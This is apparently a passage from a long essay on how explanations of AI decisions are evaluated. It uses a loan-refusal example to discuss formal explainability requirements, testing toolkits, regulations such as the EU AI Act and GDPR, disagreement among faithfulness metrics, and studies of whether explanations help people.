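In this logic, a person knows something if it is true in every situation they cannot tell apart from the actual one. Suppose the lender tells P only that the reason for the rejection was low income, and P cannot tell whether the threshold is 4 points or 5. A high income would have been enough at 4 but not at 5, so P does not know whether it would have been enough. If P can rely on the sentence "A high income would have been enough", P can rule out a threshold of 5 and therefore knows that it would have been.

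Finkbeiner and Siber compare two versions of a simple hiring system. In each round, the applicant applies with a job type and a gender, and gets an offer if both match what the recruiter wants. Only one version shows the applicant the recruiter's preferences after the decision. Applicants have the same chance of an offer in both, but only the version that reveals the preferences meets the requirement, because in the other a rejected applicant knows only that something should have been different.

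An explanation can meet this requirement without being actionable. For example, a woman might learn only that she would have got the job if she were a man, which would help her sue but would not help her reapply. "Knows" also assumes a perfect reasoner, so proving that P has enough information to work out the answer does not show that P will work it out.

*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) also applies this approach to privacy. Its example is an auction in which the price falls at each step until someone bids. A losing bidder who cannot see the other bids does not know how much earlier they needed to bid to win. Revealing all the bids would tell them, but it would also show everyone what the others were willing to pay. A designer can write the explainability and privacy requirements in the same language, and a prototype program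 checks whether a system meets them.

The loan letters can leak information in a similar way. P's neighbour has a low income but got a loan. If P learns that the model refuses everyone with a low income and many open loans, P can infer that the neighbour had few open loans. None of the lender's six tests would detect this.

The prototype handles systems with up to several thousand states. Twelve yes-or-no features already make 4,096 profiles, and many real models use more features, with more than two values each. Proof is therefore realistic for small models and for the rules around a large one, such as those that decide who receives which letter, but testers will have to check most large models on samples.

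### Testing toolkits

Developers do not have to program every measure themselves. Quantus, which Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, is a free software library for testing explanations of neural networks. It sorts its measures into six groups:

- faithfulness, or soundness
- robustness, or whether similar cases get similar explanations
- localisation, or whether the explanation points to the part of the input that people have marked as relevant
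- complexity, or how many features the explanation relies on
- randomisation, or whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model
- axiomatic measures, such as whether attributions add up to the output.

OpenXAI, which Chirag Agarwal and colleagues released in the same year, combines datasets, trained models and explanation methods with measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. The fairness measures check whether explanations are worse for some groups of people than for others, a difference that an overall average would hide.

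Both toolkits make it easier to repeat a test, but neither measures novelty or tests whether a particular person could act on an explanation. They also mainly test feature attributions. The lender could use them to check the numbers behind a letter, but would still have to write its own tests for the letter itself.

A toolkit's score also depends on its definition of the right answer. For models that add up weighted features, one group of OpenXAI's soundness measures compares the attribution with the model's weights. SHAP's attribution for P matches SHAP's own definition exactly, but these measures would score it lower because it ranks open loans above income, which has the largest weight.

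*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) criticizes the lack of agreed standards for explanations, for which there are only many different metrics. It proposes that a trustworthy method should at least be consistent with itself and with other methods, and finds that several popular methods are not. It also recommends relying less on human evaluation and more on rigorous technical tests. That is reasonable for soundness, but not for novelty or actionability, which depend on the person receiving the explanation.

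### The fact sheet for LIME

A developer can describe an explainer's properties on a standard form instead of running tests. Sokol and Flach designed their checklist for this purpose and completed it for LIME as an example.

| Property | What Sokol and Flach report about LIME |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Testers should measure its error in three places: around the case, around the nearest decision boundary and over the whole dataset |
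| Completeness | None: an explanation applies only to the case it was made for |
| Consistency | Explanations may be unstable, because LIME relies on random samples |
| Actionability | It shows how important a feature is, but not how much a change in it would matter |
| Novelty | Not considered |
| Parsimony | For tables of data, LIME can select a few features; for text, it can show only the top words |

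The entry on soundness is useful advice. The surrogate that used only income matched the loan model perfectly around P but did much worse near the threshold and over all applicants, so testing it in only one of these places would have been misleading. But the sheet contains no error figures for LIME, and no general figure could exist, since the error depends on the model and the data. A lender that read the sheet would know what to measure but not whether LIME was sound enough for its own model.

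The entries on completeness and novelty are more conclusive because they follow from LIME's design. LIME has no information about what the reader already knows, so it cannot account for novelty with any model or data. A sheet can therefore rule out an explainer that was not designed to do what the lender needs.

The entry on consistency shows that a sheet can be wrong. According to the sheet, nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations. But the paper that the sheet accompanies cites studies that found them unstable, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had compared LIME's explanations of similar cases in 2018. This was probably an oversight, since Sokol and Flach did not create LIME and had no obvious reason to hide its flaws. A company describing its own product would have more reason to leave out bad results.

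Sokol and Flach propose keeping the sheets online, where other people can correct them, and suggest that regulators could use them too. They compare the sheets to nutrition labels. People can trust a nutrition label partly because an inspector can send the food to a laboratory, and a regulator would similarly need access to the lender's model and letters. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) distinguishes an "explainable" model, which allows for explanation, from an "explained" one, for which somebody has verified an explanation. A fact sheet describes what a method could do for the lender, but somebody has to test P's letter to show that it is true.

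### What standards and laws require

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its audience should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and that the system should operate only within the limits it was designed for. The third principle corresponds to soundness, but NIST set no thresholds for any of the four, and following them is voluntary.

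The engineering standard IEEE 7001, also from 2021, comes closer to a test. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. To reach level 3 for users, a system must be able to answer "Why did you just do that?", and level 4 adds "What would you do if…?" A lender can check whether its system has these functions. But the levels mainly describe what kind of information is available, so a system that gives wrong answers might still reach level 3. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification from 2025, describes methods that can meet different people's needs for explanation, but sets no minimum that every system must reach.

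Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, which here would be the lender, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These words cover parsimony, completeness and soundness, but they apply to the instructions, not to P's letter. Article 86 requires P's explanation to be clear and meaningful, and to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because only the main elements are required, the explanation can omit others, but the article does not specify how many.

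The EU Court of Justice has been more specific about an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much she can see.

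| Text | Properties it asks for | Properties it does not mention |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's principles | Soundness | Completeness, consistency, actionability, novelty, parsimony |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Soundness, completeness and parsimony of the instructions; actionability for the lender | Consistency, novelty |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Completeness, but only for the main elements | Soundness, consistency, actionability, novelty, parsimony |
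| GDPR, as the Court reads it | Soundness and parsimony; a counterfactual may be enough | Completeness, consistency, novelty |

Article 86 surely implies soundness, since a false explanation is hardly meaningful. It also does not mention consistency, and that omission matters more, because a lender could rerun its explainer until it got a convenient reason. The explainer tested above that always gives "low income" would have trouble satisfying the Court's judgment, because the model does not actually apply that rule.

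None of the legal wording specifies a measure. When the Daimler Truck practitioners checked their requirements against the law, they struggled to interpret the abstract terms and had no legal expert to ask. The EU's harmonised standards were meant to help, because a system that conforms to them counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

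The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for postponing many of the rules. For credit assessment, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the postponed articles in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit assessment as high-risk have been postponed, so P may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

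Even then, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private lender that introduces its model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never owe P an explanation under the Act. If people wrote the model's rules entirely by hand, the Act may not apply at all. P has a stronger claim under the GDPR, which already covers significant decisions that a lender fully automates.

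## Whether explanations that pass the tests help people

A lender whose letters pass all six acceptance tests still does not know whether they help applicants. That would follow only if a high score meant that the explanation had the property being tested, and if that property benefited the reader. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

### Whether measures of soundness agree

Suppose the lender wants to give P only one reason, either "low income" or "many open loans". It could test each reason for comprehensiveness by removing the named feature, and for sufficiency by keeping only that feature. In both tests, it would replace the removed values with values from randomly chosen applicants.

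| Reason given to P | Chance of refusal without the named feature (lower is better) | Chance of refusal with only the named feature (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 50% | 37% |
| Many open loans | 100% | 53% |

"Low income" scores better on comprehensiveness, and "many open loans" scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures, the third being infidelity, which measures how well an attribution's numbers predict changes in the model's score. They argue that none of the three is mistaken, because each tests a different claim. A bare list of features leaves open whether the decision depended on them or whether they were enough to produce it. The lender therefore has to decide which claim it is making in its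 letter before it can choose a measure.

The law may not settle this. American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official guidance describes two acceptable ways of choosing them. The lender can cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below people who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, P is furthest behind on open loans and then on income. Compared with those who score exactly 4, P is 1.68 points behind on both open loans and credit history, but only 0.48 behind on income. A letter with two reasons would therefore mention income under the first method but not the second.

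Some measures can also give a good score to a bad explanation. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, included a fake explainer in their tests on 50 photographs. It ignores the model and highlights the whole picture except one corner. One measure hides whatever the explainer did not highlight and records how much confidence the model loses. The fake got a perfect score because only that corner was hidden. On another measure, which deletes the most important pixels first, it came last, scoring 24.3 against 3.8 for the best real method (lower is better).

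Some measures agree with each other more than others do. *DocXEval* (2026) compared 13 explainers on models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using 17 measures. Five measures of soundness ranked the explainers similarly, but infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others. Infidelity gave nearly every explainer the same score, and monotonicity, which is either 0 or 1, was usually 0. The five that agreed all remove features and used the same replacement values, so they could share a weakness. Three measures of parsimony correlated moderately with each other, at about 0.54 to 0.66, but had little or no correlation with a fourth.

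Pooling results across datasets and models can overstate how well measures of explanation quality agree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) ranks explanation methods by turning each method's explanations into a predictor and testing it on new cases. This ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with an established soundness measure when the paper pooled all its datasets and models, but 0.45 within a single dataset and model. A developer choosing an explainer has one dataset and one model, so the lower figure applies. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large benchmark, warns that relying on a few measures can bias the ranking of methods.

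### Testing the measures themselves

Disagreement would matter less if we knew which measures to trust. Nobody has the correct explanation of a large model to check the measures against, so researchers look for cases where they at least know which of two explanations is worse.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness by counting how often each one preferred a real explanation to a random one. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other measures they tried. This is an easy test, though, because a measure that can recognise a random explanation may still fail to tell a good explanation from a slightly worse one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to explanations written by language models. The researchers edit the model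 so that they know which of two explanations is faithful. Guessing would be right half the time, and no measure beat that on every model and task.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for testing measures of explanation quality without a known correct explanation. It makes small disturbances, which should leave a measure's results almost unchanged, and large ones, which should change them. A measure that fails either check is unreliable, but one that passes both may still measure something other than soundness, such as how much the altered inputs differ from the model's training data.

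Researchers can also build the right explanation into the data, as they have done for images. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends this to tables and time series, including explanations of single cases.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a measure should also report how they validated it, when it is known to fail and how it relates to other measures of the same property. A card for infidelity could include a warning that the measure barely distinguished the explainers in *DocXEval*, which a lender would find more useful than another definition.

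### Three levels of evaluation

Even a perfect measure of soundness would not show that sound explanations help. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation, which Liao and colleagues summarise. They are, from the most to the least expensive:

- Application-grounded: real people do the real task. The lender would send different letters to refused applicants and record who later gets a loan.
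- Human-grounded: people do a simplified task. Volunteers would read letters to imaginary applicants and predict what the model would decide about others.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part. A program would check the letters against the model, as it does in most of the lender's acceptance tests.

Developers use the simpler levels of evaluation in the hope of identifying the same best explanation as they would by testing people on the real task. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption in 2020. In one experiment, people predicted what an AI would decide about the fat content of meals. In another, people made the decisions themselves with the AI's advice. An explanation's performance on the prediction task did not predict its performance on the decision task.

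Liao and colleagues suggest that people with an AI adviser need to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and that the prediction task does not test this. For example, a loan officer who can predict the model's outputs perfectly may still follow its mistakes.

P, however, wants to know what the model would do if P earned more or paid off some loans, so predicting the model is a large part of P's real task. I would not discard simplified tasks because of Buçinca's result, but whether they are a good substitute for the real task depends on what the explainee is trying to do.

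### Comparing automatic scores with human results

Several studies have tested whether explanations with better automatic scores help people more. Baer and colleagues review the main ones. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Many participants did well despite poor explanations, probably because they could recognise what was in the picture.

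Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to study a model's decisions with explanations, then predict its decisions on new images. They found no clear link between the explanations' soundness scores and how accurately people predicted, and on some datasets people did worse with the explanations that scored higher. Kares and colleagues later compared three methods of highlighting images and found that the best method depended on whether they used automatic scores, participants' performance on tasks or participants' own ratings.

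These results are weaker evidence against soundness than they seem, because the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and the differences in their scores were often small. Baer and colleagues therefore varied only soundness, and found that it did affect how well people predicted an AI's decisions. Lower soundness mainly reduced the number of people who learned the pattern in those decisions, rather than making everyone slightly worse. With perfectly sound explanations, some people became very accurate while others stayed close to guessing. At 70% and 55% soundness, nobody got more than three-quarters of the predictions right.

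*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic measures of counterfactuals with ratings from 167 people. They rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. This score measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size, including the one for the number of features changed, a common measure of parsimony.

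The results also varied by topic. The number of changes correlated fairly strongly with some ratings of the mushroom explanations, but no measure correlated significantly with ratings of the heart disease ones. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. I am less sure about the direction of these preferences, because the rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and they do not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations.

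Combining the measures did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of model, and on average the models predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean. The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could have missed modest relationships, but it is good evidence that these measures cannot replace people's opinions.

Every counterfactual in the study changed the model's output, so the results are not evidence about soundness. The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they could use them.

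### Decisions made with an AI's advice

People most often hope that explanations will help them decide when to follow an AI. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. A larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 covered 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference.

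Explanations can help in some settings and harm in others even if their average effect is zero. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

A sound explanation describes how the model reached its output, which is often not enough to tell whether the output is right. Suppose the loan model rejects two applicants because of low income and many open loans, and one of them would have repaid. The loan officer sees the same true explanation for both. To catch the mistake, the officer needs information the model lacks, such as the fact that one applicant is about to start a better job. An explanation can help if it shows that the model did not account for the new job, but not if the officer just finds the stated reasons sensible. Martens and colleagues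 describe a similar risk for a doctor who follows bad advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even though the model works differently.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether explanations help P, who is not deciding whether to trust the model. An explanation that is useless to the loan officer could still help P learn how to get a loan.

### What studies in healthcare have measured

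Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 studies with real users, nearly all with medically trained participants. The table shows how many studies considered the nearest equivalent of each of the six properties, and any links that the review describes between that equivalent and understanding or usefulness.

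| Property in the review | Nearest of the six | Studies, out of 82 | Link to understanding or usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Soundness | 1 | None described |
| Completeness | Completeness | 3 | None described |
| Representativeness (similar explanations for similar cases) | Consistency | 3 | None described |
| Relevance to the task | Actionability | 25 | None described |
| Information expectedness | Novelty, reversed | 25 | Both |
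| Size | Parsimony | 13 | Indirect: one study linked size to mental effort, and another linked effort to usefulness |

The best-supported link is with whether doctors expected the information in an explanation. This is closer to coherence than to any of the six properties, and the link may partly reflect that people more easily accept what they already believe. Only one study covers soundness, which researchers usually put first. The empty cells mostly reflect a lack of research, so they do not show that the properties make no difference.

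Some evidence also supports contrast, another property outside the six. One study found that explanations seemed more useful when they distinguished the prediction from the alternatives, and another found that explanations without such contrasts led to poor understanding.

The evidence for the existing links is not strong. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. In the qualitative studies, the reviewers counted a link when the study's authors said that one property affected another. Of the 33 studies that assessed understanding, most relied on participants' own reports, and only two used questionnaires that tested what participants thought the model was doing.

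### Why asking people is not enough

People think they understand how things work better than they do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Wilson and Marsh's participants discovered this when they tried to explain zips, but a reader who only receives an explanation never has to explain anything.

Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were perfectly sound. With less sound explanations, satisfied participants were no more likely to be accurate, so the ratings were uninformative when people needed a warning. Some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was looking for, so even a good test of one kind of understanding can miss a failure of another.

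People can understand an explanation without understanding the model. In one study in the healthcare review, most experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the major and minor factors, but did not feel that they understood how the model worked. Asking them only whether the explanation was clear would not have revealed this.

Explanations also make people more likely to believe the claims they support, as Koehler found. If P reads a reason for the refusal and then agrees that the refusal makes sense, the lender cannot tell whether P has learned something or merely been persuaded. In some experiments even incorrect explanations increased trust, while in others nonsensical ones reduced it, so people notice some errors but not all.

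The seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues recommends measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand. The lender could ask P to rate the statement "I understand why I was refused", and then ask whether clearing the open loans would have been enough. If P strongly agrees and then answers "yes", the letter has left P confident but wrong, which may be worse than leaving P confused.

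### Whether only results for people should count

Because automatic scores predict human results poorly, one could argue that researchers should ignore the properties and test only whether explanations help people. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues come close to this position for healthcare. They reject testing against known correct answers because an explanation's success depends on its user and context. Stumpf and colleagues, by contrast, recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before running any study with users.

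Testing only results would let some false explanations through. Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant that the model refuses people with low incomes, then records whether those who later get a high income are approved. About 97% of refused applicants would be approved if they had a high income, so the letter would seem very effective. But the model approves 63% of people with low incomes. Friends of P who have low incomes, clean histories and few loans might hear about the letter and never apply. A study of refused applicants would miss this harm, but checking the letter against the model would reveal the error immediately.

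Testing only an explanation's properties would miss other failures, such as a true letter that leads P to pay off the open loans in vain. The lender's actionability test is meant to catch such letters, but it relies on the lender's guesses about how people read them.

I think the case for needing both is much stronger. Most of the evidence against automatic measures concerns their use for ranking explainers or predicting people's opinions. It gives a developer good reason not to spend months raising a soundness score from 0.85 to 0.88, but it does not show that people do as well with false explanations as with true ones. In the experiments where researchers deliberately made explanations wrong, including those by Spitzer and colleagues and by Baer and colleagues, people did worse.

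The order that Stumpf and colleagues recommend also saves effort and protects participants, since checking a letter against the loan model takes a fraction of a second, and a misleading letter could make a real applicant lose a year. The lender could discard any letter that fails this check and then show the remaining versions to different groups of volunteers. Each volunteer would say which changes would get P a loan, and the lender would check the answers against the model. If more people answer correctly after reading the version that warns P about the open loans, the lender should use it, even if readers say they prefer a shorter one.
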